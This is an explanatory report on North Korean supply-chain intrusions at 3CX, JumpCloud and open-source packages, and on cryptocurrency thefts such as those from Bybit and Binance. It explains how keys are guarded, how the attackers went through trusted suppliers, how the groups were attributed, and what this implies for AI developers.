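# North Korean software supply-chain attacks on cryptocurrency firms and what they imply for AI developers

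## How cryptocurrency keys are guarded and why attackers go through suppliers

Hackers working for the North Korean state have been stealing cryptocurrency since at least 2017. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, from TRM Labs, which traces payments on public blockchains, put the total at about $12.8 billion over 100 incidents as of late October 2026, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the total.

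Some of these thefts began with a software supply-chain compromise, an intrusion that reaches its victim through software or a service the victim already trusts. The attackers first broke into a firm or project whose software the target already used, then got into the target through that software. The supplier's affected customers and users are called downstream victims. Sometimes a victim is itself a supplier, and the attackers go on to use it against its own customers. This is called a cascading compromise.

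The main cases are the 2023 intrusions at 3CX, which makes a telephone application for businesses, and JumpCloud, which manages logins and devices; the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, carried out through a wallet interface called Safe{Wallet}; and a series of poisoned open-source packages in 2025 and 2026. One of those packages ran inside the process that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. AI developers depend on many of the same kinds of suppliers as cryptocurrency firms. They also guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which a thief with access can copy as files.

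### Private keys and signed transfers

A blockchain is a ledger of payments that many computers hold in identical copies. Each ordinary account has two numbers. The public one works roughly like an account number. The other, the private key, is a very large secret number that its holder uses to compute a digital signature from the exact text of a payment order. Changing even one digit of the amount makes the signature invalid. Anyone can check the signature against the public number, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public number.

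Before accepting a payment, the ledger's computers check little more than the signature and whether the account holds enough money. They cannot distinguish a signature the owner intended from one made by a thief with a copy of the key, or by an owner who was mistaken about what the order contained.

The owner also cannot reverse the payment. A bank can sometimes hold or reverse a transfer because it keeps the record, but no single institution controls a blockchain's record. Once the blockchain's computers have added a payment and later entries after it, undoing the payment would require most of them to agree to rewrite the ledger. In practice, the money returns only if whoever now controls it signs a new payment or if someone seizes it.

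Stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to redeem for ordinary currency, usually dollars, are a partial exception. The issuer can block an address from moving them, whereas bitcoin and ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) have no issuer. But a thief can swap stablecoins for ether before the issuer acts, as happened in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, the largest in the history of cryptocurrency. According to the investigators' timeline in Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), money began to leave at about 4:20 p.m. Eastern Time, and the first freezes came at 5:14. In between, the thief swapped $325 million of stablecoins for $285 million of ether, giving up 12% of their value to put the money beyond an issuer's reach.

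Stablecoin issuers and a council with emergency powers over the Arbitrum network eventually froze nearly $2.7 billion, by TRM Labs' count. Two weeks after the theft, the FBI said the United States had seized more than $1.2 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026). Such freezes and seizures depend on investigators catching up with the money after it has been stolen, and the thief had a head start of most of an hour.

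### How firms protect the key

Because a signature is final, firms put most of their effort into guarding the key. How tightly they can guard it depends on what the account is for. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges keep some funds in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet and pay out without human involvement, because customers expect withdrawals within minutes. One of Binance's hot wallets had processed more than 31 million transactions, including 18.9 million outgoing ones, too many for staff to approve by hand.

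A firm can keep money that customers do not need today in a cold wallet, an account whose signing keys are stored off internet-connected machines so that a remote hacker cannot copy them. The firm still has to move funds out occasionally, for example to top up a hot wallet. The key stays offline throughout, but someone usually prepares the payment order on an ordinary online computer, then carries it to the key to be signed and carries the signature back.

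A multisignature wallet addresses a different risk, that one key holder might be dishonest, careless or under duress. It moves funds only when a set number of separate key holders sign, such as three out of five. On Ethereum, the wallet is a small program stored on the blockchain that counts valid signatures and releases the funds when there are enough.

Key holders often sign with a hardware device about the size of a USB stick, which creates the key and never releases it. The laptop sends the device a payment order, which the device shows on a small screen. When the holder presses a button to approve it, the device sends back only the signature. Malicious software on the laptop can send the device a payment order to sign, but it can't read the key.

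This works well as long as the screen is informative. For a plain payment, it shows a recipient and an amount, which a careful person can compare with what they meant to send. A transaction that calls a program on the blockchain is harder to check because it contains a long string of encoded instructions, and many devices show only that string or a short fingerprint of it. Approving a transaction without a readable description on the device of what it will do is called blind signing. The holder must then rely on the laptop's display to know what the transaction does, although the device was meant to protect them from a compromised laptop.

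Blind signing also weakens multisignature wallets. Requiring three signatures instead of one adds security when the signers check the transaction independently. If they all read the same description on the same web page, a false one misleads all three.

A cryptocurrency firm is "well defended" here only in the sense that its keys are hard to copy and, in a multisignature wallet, a single key is useless on its own. The laptops, servers and web pages that prepare transactions and submit them for signing may still be insecure.

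Binance's *Security Incident Update*, its first statement after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The company suspected that the attacker had used an engineer's laptop to reach an internal service and submit withdrawals. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the fuller account that Binance gave in November. That account starts in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance caught this and replaced the machine, but the hackers had already learned a good deal about the development team. In September, during the second interview for a fake job, another engineer downloaded a test assignment containing malicious code, which the company's security software missed. From that machine the hackers took over two more in October and reached the wallet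 tools. They then used stolen employee credentials to make Binance's own signing service send the first transfers, worth almost $400 million. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed while staff were still investigating.

On Ethereum, the attacker did not need a signature for each payment. Since May 2025, the holder of an ordinary Ethereum account has been able to sign an authorisation that lets a program act for the account. Chainalysis found that the attacker submitted valid authorisations of this kind, which let a Binance hot wallet run the attacker's code, and then emptied the wallet. According to Donnelly, the attacker did this without stealing Binance's keys.

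These were hot wallets, which sign transactions automatically by design, so the theft is weak evidence of how well cold storage would have held up. According to Binance, the hackers tricked employees directly rather than going through the supply chain.

### Why go through a supplier

The direct approach still works, but it is also the one cryptocurrency firms watch for most closely. Binance said publicly that it had stopped 57 North Korean attempts during 2026, including fake job offers, malware posing as developer tools, and malicious video-conferencing software. Each of these methods relied on an employee accepting something new from a stranger.

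A customer already knows its supplier and has decided to let in what the supplier sends, often setting its systems to accept it without further checks. The supplier may also spend less on security than a firm holding billions of dollars, and breaking into one supplier can give attackers a way into many customers at once.

The drawback for the attacker is that a compromised product reaches thousands of machines that hold nothing of interest, and any of their owners may notice and report the compromise. An attacker after cryptocurrency has to find the few valuable victims and act before that happens.

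What the attacker borrows depends on the supplier. Four sorts of trust matter in the North Korean cases.

#### A program that someone installs

People install a program and its updates because they trust the company behind them. With code signing, the company adds a cryptographic signature to each release, which shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. Windows checks this signature before it names a verified publisher for an installer. The signature protects well against tampering after the company signs the release, but not against an attacker who alters the program inside the company before then.

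The build environment is the set of machines that turn source code into the program shipped to users. Many companies run it as an automatic pipeline, known as CI/CD. When a developer saves a change, even a spelling correction, a server assembles, tests and signs a new version. An intruder in that server can insert code before the signing step, so that the malicious code ships with the company's signature. Customers of 3CX received a program that had been tampered with in this way.

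#### A service that manages logins and devices

An identity provider is a service that controls who can log in to a company's systems. Employees sign in once and can then open email, the payroll site and the source code. Most identity providers offer multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code sent to the employee's phone. After a successful login, the system issues a session token, a temporary credential that works for whoever holds it until it expires. The token lets employees keep working without entering their password again. It also lets a thief who copies it get around MFA, because MFA is checked only at login.

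Some identity providers, such as JumpCloud, also manage their customers' laptops and can install programs on them remotely. An intruder who controls such a service can use the same feature to install programs without having to trick the customer.

#### A web interface that shows what is being signed

A browser fetches a web page's code from the supplier's server, so the supplier can change that code between visits without the visitor installing or accepting an update. Anyone who can alter the files on the server therefore controls what visitors see, and can show one customer something different from everyone else. If a firm's key holders read their transactions on such a page and then sign blind, the page is effectively part of the wallet. Bybit's key holders relied on Safe{Wallet} in this way.

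#### An open-source package that a computer pulls in automatically

Programmers usually build on packages, which are free libraries that others publish in public registries, and those packages often depend on further packages. A single command downloads a package and everything it depends on, often in the newest versions available, and may run scripts included with them. The package maintainer, who has the right to publish new versions, is often a volunteer whom the companies using the package have never heard of.

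In March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer account for axios, a JavaScript library with tens of millions of weekly downloads, and released two poisoned versions. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) remark in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* that users of shared code extend trust "they may not realize they are placing". The attacker had only about three hours, but automatic systems fetch packages at all hours. One countermeasure is a minimum release age, a setting that blocks package versions published too recently for others to have checked them.

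### The groups and their names

When analysts at a security firm see the same malware, servers and habits in several intrusions, they treat the intrusions as the work of one cluster and name it. Larsen and colleagues at Google tied the axios compromise to a cluster they call UNC1069 because the malware was an updated version of a tool UNC1069 had used before, and a VPN machine known from that group's operations had connected to the attacker's server. Each firm sees different victims and decides for itself which intrusions belong together, so one group tends to have several names.

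Google and its incident-response arm Mandiant label hacking groups with "UNC", for "uncategorized", followed by a number. Microsoft names groups after weather and uses "Sleet" for every group it traces to North Korea. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, uses "Pisces" for North Korean groups. TraderTraitor is the US government's term.

| Google and Mandiant | Microsoft | Other names | Cases |
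|---|---|---|---|
| UNC4736 | Citrine Sleet | AppleJeus, Gleaming Pisces | 3CX (2023) |
| UNC4899 | Jade Sleet | TraderTraitor, Pukchong, Slow Pisces | JumpCloud (2023), Bybit (2025) |
| UNC1069 | Sapphire Sleet | BlueNoroff, Stardust Chollima, APT38 | axios (2026) |

The rows are approximate. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, lists AppleJeus with UNC4736 and Citrine Sleet, but MITRE warns of such lists in general, "We do not represent these names as exact overlaps". During the JumpCloud investigation, Mandiant said only that its group UNC4899 "likely" corresponded to the government's TraderTraitor, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Malpedia, a reference library on malware, now gives the two names as synonyms in its *TraderTraitor* entry.

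The bottom row is the loosest grouping. It rests mainly on two firms' attributions of the same attack, the axios compromise, which Microsoft (2026) blamed on Sapphire Sleet and Google blamed on UNC1069. MITRE ATT&CK groups the other names in that row with Sapphire Sleet, and they may cover more people than Google's label does. The division between the lower two rows is also unclear. Malpedia notes that TraderTraitor may be the work of operators formerly behind APT38, while Wiz's *UNC4899, Jade Sleet* applies the name TraderTraitor to a series of malicious cryptocurrency applications and attributes them to a group also known as APT38 and BlueNoroff.

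Investigators agree much more on which country was responsible than on which team. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean activity it calls TraderTraitor. Chainalysis had already linked the theft to North Korea by tracing the money. North Korea denies the accusation, which Kim Yo Jong, speaking for the government, called "absurd".

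## 3CX: one poisoned program used to poison another

In March 2023, customers of 3CX began downloading a telephone app that UNC4736 had altered inside the company. The hackers had got into 3CX through another company's altered program, which a 3CX employee had installed on a personal computer. Mandiant, which 3CX hired to investigate, had never before seen one software supply-chain compromise lead to another, and MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) lists the attack as the first publicly documented cascading compromise of this kind. Writing for Google in 2026, Vanderlee and Carrera still cite it alongside the 2020 SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies altered a widely used program at its maker, as an event that shaped how the security industry thinks about supply chains.

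3CX says its customers include more than 600,000 organisations, among them American Express, Toyota and Britain's National Health Service. The company was valuable to cryptocurrency thieves because some of its customers were cryptocurrency firms.

### A retired trading program

Trading Technologies makes software that banks, brokers and funds use to trade futures and other derivatives. In September 2018 it announced that it would retire X_TRADER, one of its older products, and it did so in April 2020. A company spokesperson called the program "very niche" in an interview for Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*, and said that nobody could use it without a Trading Technologies account.

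The hackers broke into Trading Technologies in 2021. By November they had signed an X_TRADER installer with the company's own code-signing certificate. The installer contained a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an outsider control the machine. It was then available on the company's real website, so someone who downloaded it there and checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

Nobody has publicly explained how the hackers produced that signature. According to American Banker's *Cyberattack on trading platform led to conferencing software breach*, Mandiant found evidence that the hackers had compromised Trading Technologies' software development environment as early as 2021, which might have let them use the normal signing process. Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* notes that this would be strange, because nobody would have noticed the company's servers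 building a product it had dropped more than a year before. Trading Technologies said it could not easily find out what happened because it had switched off the machines that ran X_TRADER. The certificate expired in October 2022, but the company had not revoked it by late April 2023. Revoking it mattered even after it expired, because Windows can keep accepting a signature made while a certificate was valid.

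Google's Weidemann (2022) reported in *Countering threats from North Korea* that, from February 7 to 9, 2022, the website also contained hidden code that could send visitors to an attack on the Chrome browser. The attack used a flaw that Google did not fix until February 14. The hackers served the attack only at certain times, presumably when they expected a particular person to visit. The same campaign targeted more than 85 people in cryptocurrency and financial technology.

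Google published this on March 24, 2022, and named the Trading Technologies site. Google's researchers evidently did not know that the site also offered a poisoned installer, which stayed up for months afterward.

By Trading Technologies' figures, the altered X_TRADER installer was on its website before the browser attack. MITRE puts the attack two months before the site was "known to deliver" the installer, which would mean February and April 2022. American Banker reports that the 3CX employee downloaded it in April, so MITRE's delivery date is probably that of the earliest download Mandiant knew about. Trading Technologies later told Zero Day that 97 people had downloaded the installer, all between November 1, 2021 and July 26, 2022, and that the file had been available until August.

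### From a personal computer to the build servers

3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* gives the fullest account of what happened next. The employee installed X_TRADER, which contained a backdoor that Mandiant named VEILEDSIGNAL. The backdoor gave the hackers administrator-level control of the computer, while the trading program worked normally. Neither company has explained why an employee of a telephone-software firm wanted a trading program.

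VEILEDSIGNAL was hard to spot from its network traffic. Symantec's *X_Trader Supply Chain Attack Affects Critical Infrastructure Organizations in U.S. and Europe* describes how it could insert itself into a running Chrome, Firefox or Edge browser and take instructions from an address on Trading Technologies' website. The traffic would have looked like a browser visiting the site of a company whose software was on the machine.

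Mandiant believes the hackers stole the employee's 3CX login from this computer. Two days after infecting it, they used the login to enter 3CX's network through its VPN, the encrypted connection that lets staff work from outside the office. This is the earliest trace of them that Mandiant found inside the company. Zero Day reports that the login had administrator-level access.

Inside 3CX's network, the hackers collected more credentials and moved from machine to machine. They used a free tool that relays connections between networks, and disguised it with the file name of Windows' built-in antivirus program. Eventually they controlled the build environments for the Windows and macOS versions of the 3CX app.

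The attackers tried to make their malware hard to investigate. On Windows computers, they installed a program Mandiant calls TAXHAUL, which decrypted and started other malware. According to 3CX's *Initial Results from Mandiant Incident Response*, the key was different on every infected computer, so an investigator who copied the encrypted file could not open it on another computer.

Published estimates of when the hackers entered 3CX differ by more than half a year. American Banker and SiliconANGLE (2023), both relying on Mandiant, date the X_TRADER download or installation to April 2022. The VPN login came two days after infection, so by this dating the hackers were inside 3CX for nearly a year before anyone caught them. MITRE dates the start of the campaign to November 2022, as did an early analysis by the security firm Volexity, cited by ReversingLabs. SecurityWeek's *Cascading Supply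 Chain Attack* pointed out the conflict at the time and suggested that the break-in might have come much earlier than the autumn.

April is the better estimate. Volexity was working from outside the company, before Mandiant had published its findings, and examined the servers and public files that the hackers had set up to support the altered app. Those can show when the hackers were preparing to use 3CX against its customers, but by then the hackers may have been inside the company for months. The preparations were also spread over the whole period. Cisco Talos found that the hackers had registered some of their domains in February 2022, and that a file store they used had been active since December.

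The April date is uncertain. 3CX says only that the employee installed the program in 2022, and Zero Day reported that Mandiant did not know exactly when the employee downloaded it. If Trading Technologies' figures are complete, the employee downloaded it no later than July 26.

### A signed update that waited

Once they controlled the build environments, 3CX's ordinary release process built and signed an app containing the hackers' code. The security firm Huntress traced the malicious Windows program to a version 3CX signed on March 13, 2023. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a government alert, listed two Windows versions and four Mac versions as affected.

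Customers who installed the Windows version got a working phone app. When it started, it loaded a library, a file of shared code, that the hackers had altered. The library decrypted more code hidden in a second file. According to MITRE, that code picked a random date one to four weeks ahead and did nothing until the computer's clock reached it. Huntress describes a seven-day wait, which matches the low end of that range.

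A company that tested the update for a few days before giving it to all its staff would have seen no suspicious connections during the trial. Because the date was random, infected computers also did not all start contacting the same servers at once.

When the wait ended, the app fetched icon files from a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The icons contained the encrypted addresses of the hackers' servers. The app contacted one of these servers and downloaded a small program that sent back details of the computer and the user's browsing history. The browsing history could help hackers looking for cryptocurrency identify useful targets, such as an employee who spends the day on an exchange's administration pages.

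### Choosing the victims

Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* reports that the hackers installed a backdoor, which Kaspersky named Gopuram, on a few machines that interested them. Kaspersky had been tracking Gopuram since finding it at a cryptocurrency firm in Southeast Asia in 2020, and had seen few victims since. In March 2023 the number of victims rose, and Kaspersky traced the increase to the 3CX app.

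Gopuram lets its operator read and change files, start programs, and load extra modules that can, for example, falsify the dates on files or insert code into other running programs. Kaspersky concluded that Gopuram was the operation's main tool and that everything before it was a way of delivering it. Kaspersky found Gopuram on fewer than ten machines and observed that the hackers were specifically interested in cryptocurrency companies. It did not name the firms but said they were in "western Asia", according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *North Korea Hacking Cryptocurrency Sites with 3CX Exploit*. The infected app had spread around the world, with the highest numbers in Brazil, Germany, Italy and France.

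The count of fewer than ten machines is not directly comparable with the figure of 600,000 customers. The 600,000 includes every organisation that uses 3CX, even those that made their calls through its web version, which the hackers had not altered. CRN's *3CX Attack Shows The Dangers Of ‘Alert Fatigue’ For Cybersecurity* reports that Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, thought hundreds of thousands of customers had probably downloaded the malicious app. Mandiant said it did not know how many had. Huntress, which was watching about 8,000 computers with 3CX software, sent out 2,783 reports of the malicious version. The count of fewer than ten comes from computers running Kaspersky's products, so there may have been Gopuram infections that Kaspersky could not see.

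Other evidence also suggests that the selection was narrow. The security company CrowdStrike saw hackers typing commands by hand on infected computers only "in a small number of cases". 3CX said in its first public alert that the malicious files had stayed dormant on the vast majority of systems.

Timing explains some of that dormancy, though, because security firms exposed the operation on March 29, sixteen days after 3CX signed the malicious Windows version. If the malware was equally likely to pick any activation date from seven to 28 days ahead, it had only about a 43% chance of activating before the exposure even on a computer that installed the update on the day of signing, and about a 10% chance on one that installed it a week later. The hackers had probably not yet looked at most of the machines they had infected. It is unknown how many cryptocurrency firms they would have targeted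 with another month.

The hackers spent well over a year on the two software companies, but no one has publicly tied a theft to the operation. "We haven't seen direct monetization of these intrusions," Ben Read of Mandiant told reporters in April 2023, and Zero Day found no evidence that the hackers had taken any cryptocurrency before they were exposed. By contrast, United Nations investigators later linked two thefts worth about $147.5 million to the JumpCloud intrusion, The Record reported. The firms that received Gopuram remain anonymous, so a theft could have gone unreported, or investigators could have missed the connection.

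In April 2023, cryptocurrency firms were the only 3CX customers publicly known to have received further malware. MITRE also lists defence companies as targets.

The hackers also reached other organisations directly through X_TRADER. Symantec found four, two in financial trading and two energy companies that count as critical infrastructure, one in the United States and one in Europe. Symantec thought the motive was probably financial, because customers use Trading Technologies' software to trade energy futures, among other things. But it did not rule out that North Korea might make further use of its access to an energy company, even if the hackers had originally been looking for money. Symantec could not settle the matter because, although its software had detected the malware on these organisations' systems, it did not know whether the hackers had done anything there.

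According to Symantec, the four infections occurred between September and November 2022, when the installer was no longer on the website. Zero Day suggests that the victims downloaded X_TRADER by August and installed it one to three months later.

### A week of dismissed alerts

The operation came to light because antivirus programs started blocking the 3CX app. On March 22, SentinelOne, whose product monitors how running programs behave, saw a jump in detections. Its software automatically blocked the app and in some cases uninstalled it. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, customers reported this on 3CX's forum, where moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told them to contact that company.

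ITPro's *Lazarus blamed for 3CX attack as byte-to-byte code match discovered* reports Galea's March 31 account of how 3CX checked the alert. After hearing of it on March 22, the company uploaded the file to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products. No product on the site flagged the file, not even SentinelOne's own scanner, so 3CX concluded that the alert was false. It repeated the check on March 29 and got the same result. According to ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*, Galea had earlier said that the problem was reported on the evening of March 29, a week later than in this account.

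VirusTotal was a poor test of this alert. It mostly examines what a file looks like, and here the harmful part was encrypted inside a program with a valid signature. SentinelOne's product had flagged what the program did on customers' computers, so a clean VirusTotal result did not contradict it. To find out whether SentinelOne was right, 3CX would have had to run the app and watch what it did, or compare the released files with what its own source code should have produced.

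The customers' mistake is easier to understand. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel told CRN that many of them had seen antivirus software wrongly flag good programs before. They expected to find 3CX on their computers, so they doubted the antivirus instead. Fully investigating an alert can also disrupt the business. The 3CX program was signed and came from a company the customers knew, and people on the company's own forum were telling them not to worry.

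CrowdStrike ended the argument on March 29 by reporting that the signed app was contacting servers the attackers controlled and downloading more malware. The first alerts had come a week earlier, and during that week the earliest of the March 13 copies were coming out of their dormant period.

3CX confirmed the compromise the next day. It told customers to switch to its web version, and Galea told them to uninstall the desktop app. The company also decided to sign the replacement with a new certificate. But it wrongly blamed a third-party library bundled into the app, and said that attackers had not directly breached its development environment. The suspect file appeared to come from FFmpeg, a free audio and video software project. TechTarget's *Mandiant* reports that FFmpeg's developers replied that they publish only source code, so the compiled file could not have come from them. Three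 weeks later, Mandiant found that the hackers had been in 3CX's own build environments.

### The evidence against North Korea

Mandiant told 3CX that it had "high confidence" in a North Korean connection, but it was less sure which North Korean group was responsible. According to Packet Storm's *Another Supply Chain Attack Discovered During 3CX Investigation*, it had only moderate confidence that UNC4736 was related to AppleJeus, a long-running campaign of malicious cryptocurrency applications. AppleJeus is now also the name of the group behind that campaign. Kaspersky had "medium to high confidence" that the attackers were Lazarus, a broad name for North Korean state hackers that includes AppleJeus.

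Kaspersky gave four reasons for linking the attack to Lazarus. First, in 2020 it had found Gopuram and AppleJeus malware on the same machine at the Southeast Asian firm. Second, Gopuram's victims were cryptocurrency companies, which fits Lazarus's interests. Third, a malware sample with the same loading code as the 3CX malware connected to a server from an earlier AppleJeus campaign. Fourth, another malicious installer contacted a domain that several researchers had already attributed to Lazarus, and Kaspersky's data showed that one of the installer's programs carried Gopuram.

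The interest in cryptocurrency is weak evidence, because many criminals share it. The loading code derives from an open-source project that other attackers have used, as Kaspersky acknowledges, though it thought the hackers' adaptation of it was more distinctive. The reused servers and the machine with both backdoors are stronger evidence, because an outsider would have had trouble faking them years in advance.

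The malware Mandiant found inside 3CX was COLDCAT, not Gopuram, as 3CX pointed out when it published Mandiant's first results. The two companies' technical descriptions of these programs still suggest that the same people broke into 3CX and used Gopuram on its customers. Both describe a malicious library that has the same name, is started by the same Windows service, and unlocks code from the same folder with a key unique to the computer. The descriptions differ only in which program the library unlocks.

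Other researchers independently linked the attack to North Korea. The Record's *Mandiant* reports that Sophos found code in the 3CX attack that was identical, byte for byte, to samples from earlier Lazarus incidents. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that the security firm ESET found close similarities between the 3CX malware and Linux malware that Lazarus had hidden in a fake job offer from the bank HSBC.

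The oldest evidence may also be the best. Weidemann tied the attack on Trading Technologies' website to AppleJeus in March 2022, a year before anybody had heard of a problem at 3CX, so the later investigation could not have influenced him. His finding indicates that North Korean hackers controlled the website while it was offering the poisoned installer. It doesn't prove that the same hackers planted the installer, but otherwise two separate groups had broken into the same company's site at the same time.

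Older reports on 3CX often call the attackers Labyrinth Chollima, CrowdStrike's name for them in 2023. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* (2026) splits that group into two that target cryptocurrency and a third that keeps the old name and focuses on espionage. Someone who looks up the name now could therefore mistake the 3CX attack for espionage.

### Was Trading Technologies a supplier?

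Trading Technologies said that it had no business relationship with 3CX and had "no idea" why a 3CX employee would have downloaded X_TRADER. It added that nobody had any reason to download the program, because it had stopped hosting and supporting it after early 2020. In an early version of its statement, the company also said "with certainty" that this was not a supply-chain attack, but it later removed that sentence, TechTarget reports.

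Trading Technologies' own later figures contradict the claim about hosting. The company told Zero Day the next day that the altered program had been on its site from November 2021 to August 2022 and that 97 people had downloaded it. American Banker adds that the company had kept a download available after retiring X_TRADER, as some software makers do for long-standing users. The earlier claim is partly excusable, since Mandiant had told the company of the problem only on April 11, nine days before going public.

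The statement was right about the business relationship, and nobody has disputed it, but a supply-chain compromise does not require a contract. ODNI's *Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), a paper from the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, describes one as an attack on a supplier that enables a further attack on another supplier or the final target. Trading Technologies supplied X_TRADER to whoever installed it. The hackers altered the program, signed it in the company's name and distributed it from the company's website. At least two of the organisations that installed it were in financial trading, the business the program was made for.

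Companies usually manage vendor risk by keeping a list of suppliers and checking how secure each one is. Trading Technologies, which made X_TRADER, would not have been on 3CX's list because 3CX had not bought the program. The employee installed it on a personal computer, where an employer often has no say over what people install. 3CX was exposed because that computer also held a login to its network, and a poisoned game installed there would have exposed it in the same way.

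It also seems unlikely that the hackers had 3CX in mind when they altered X_TRADER, because a discontinued futures-trading program would be a poor way to reach a telephone-software company. They were probably targeting people in finance, found a software developer's employee among fewer than a hundred downloads, and realized they could use the login. If so, they realized it quickly, because they were inside 3CX's network two days later.

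3CX's own customers faced ordinary vendor risk. They had chosen the company, and the malware came in an update 3CX had signed.

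## JumpCloud: an identity and device-management service turned on its customers

In June 2023, UNC4899 attacked companies through JumpCloud after breaking into the service and adding its own instructions to the ones JumpCloud sends to customers' computers. The JumpCloud software on the companies' computers was genuine and unaltered, not a poisoned update, and it carried out the hackers' instructions as it would any others from JumpCloud.

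JumpCloud, based in Colorado, is an identity provider that also manages its customers' computers. More than 200,000 organisations use it, according to its head of security, Bob Phan (2023), in *[Security Update] Incident Details*. Dark Reading's *North Korean Attackers Targeted Crypto Companies in JumpCloud Breach* (2023) names the software company Monday.com and the fundraising site GoFundMe as customers. It also cites an estimate that JumpCloud had 0.2% of its market, so even a minor supplier in this business can send commands to many computers.

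### What the agent can do

A company that uses JumpCloud to manage its devices installs a small program, called an agent, on each laptop and server. The agent stays in contact with JumpCloud's servers. To install a program on 300 laptops, one of the company's administrators writes a short script in JumpCloud's control panel and chooses the machines. JumpCloud records the command in a database, and the agents on those machines receive and run it. JumpCloud calls this part of its product the commands framework.

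Companies of all kinds, including AI developers, use services like this so that IT staff do not have to visit every desk. The agent needs administrator rights because an ordinary user account usually cannot install software for everyone or change security settings. It also has to work without asking the user, and the company's firewall has to let its traffic through.

JumpCloud's device-management software has what a backdoor needs, so anyone who can add a command to JumpCloud's database effectively has a backdoor on every machine it manages.

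A customer could be compromised without making any mistake. Strong passwords, MFA and fully updated computers protect against someone logging in as the customer's administrator or exploiting a flaw in its machines, and the hackers did neither. Code signing did not help either, because JumpCloud's checks after the attack found that nobody had altered its source code or released programs. A customer who examined the agent would have found nothing wrong.

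JumpCloud can also send commands to a single machine, whereas the altered 3CX app went to every customer who updated. UNC4899 used JumpCloud to send commands to fewer than ten devices at fewer than five organisations, and the other customers received nothing they could have noticed or reported.

### A job left in the queue

The most complete account is Phan (2023), in *[Security Update] June 20 Incident Details and Remediation*, which JumpCloud published that September after finishing its investigation. On June 20, the hackers used spear-phishing, a deception tailored to a particular person, to get a JumpCloud software engineer to download malicious code to a company computer. This gave the hackers a developer's access to JumpCloud's systems. Mandiant (2023) also describes the first target as a JumpCloud developer.

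Two days later, the hackers used that access to reach other systems, including the one that starts and schedules the programs behind JumpCloud's service. They scheduled jobs there to run later.

JumpCloud's security tools raised an alert about the engineer's account at 2:21 a.m. UTC on June 23. The company revoked access and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected. But the jobs were already in the queue, and at 3:13 p.m. on June 27 the security team noticed that one had started. The same day, the hackers inserted commands into JumpCloud's database for a few customers' machines to download malware.

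The queued job may have inserted those orders. Phan does not say so outright, but the dates fit, and it would explain how the hackers could still act four days after losing the engineer's account. They may instead have kept a credential that JumpCloud missed. Phan lists developers' access to static credentials, which work until someone changes them, as a factor in the incident.

On June 27 JumpCloud saw no sign that the hackers had affected any customer. It replaced more credentials, rebuilt servers, stopped releasing new code, and brought in CrowdStrike and law enforcement. It rebuilt the last affected system on July 4. At 3:35 the next morning, it found the unusual instructions in the commands framework and contacted the organisations that had received them.

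As a precaution, JumpCloud also began cancelling every customer's administrator API keys that night. Customers' programs use these keys to give JumpCloud instructions. JumpCloud had found no evidence that the hackers had taken any keys, and the hackers had not needed them because they wrote to the database directly. Replacing the keys would have shut out anyone who had copied an old one, but it could not remove malware from a customer's computer.

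JumpCloud told customers only that it had cancelled their keys because of "an ongoing incident", according to ITPro's *JumpCloud reveals nation-state hackers breached internal systems, following customer speculation*. JumpCloud said publicly on July 12 that a state-sponsored group had broken in. On July 20 it named North Korea and gave the number of victims.

In July, JumpCloud dated the phishing to June 22 and the first discovery to June 27, and much of the press coverage still uses those dates. The dates it gave in September are more reliable, because it had finished investigating by then and because the revision makes it look worse. The new dates mean JumpCloud had a warning four days before the hackers attacked its customers.

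### Four Macs at a software company

Only one of the attacks on JumpCloud's customers is publicly known in any detail. Mandiant investigated it in July and described the victim only as an American software company. Duo's *North Korean Attackers Target Cryptocurrency Via JumpCloud Compromise* gives the fullest press account of what Mandiant found.

On June 27, the JumpCloud agent ran a short script that downloaded and started a backdoor. The backdoor could run commands, copy files in and out, and insert code into other running programs. Within 24 hours the hackers had installed more backdoors, including one that could load extra modules as needed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they also added settings files to make macOS start their malware automatically after a restart. Then they deleted the earlier malware.

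The Hacker News (2023) reports that the hackers targeted four Macs, all running versions of Ventura, then Apple's current operating system. According to TechTarget, Mandiant saw them go after information about the company's executives and internal security team, as well as keychains, the encrypted files in which a Mac stores passwords and keys. An executive's credentials may give access to more of the company's systems than an ordinary employee's. Knowing who works in security would help the hackers avoid the people most likely to notice them.

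The attackers did not delete all the evidence. JumpCloud's agent had logged the command that triggered the script. Apple's built-in malware protection, XProtect, had also recorded programs that broke any of five rules about suspicious behaviour, and Mandiant found the attackers' programs in those records. Apple had apparently set that part of XProtect to record programs without blocking them, so the malware still ran.

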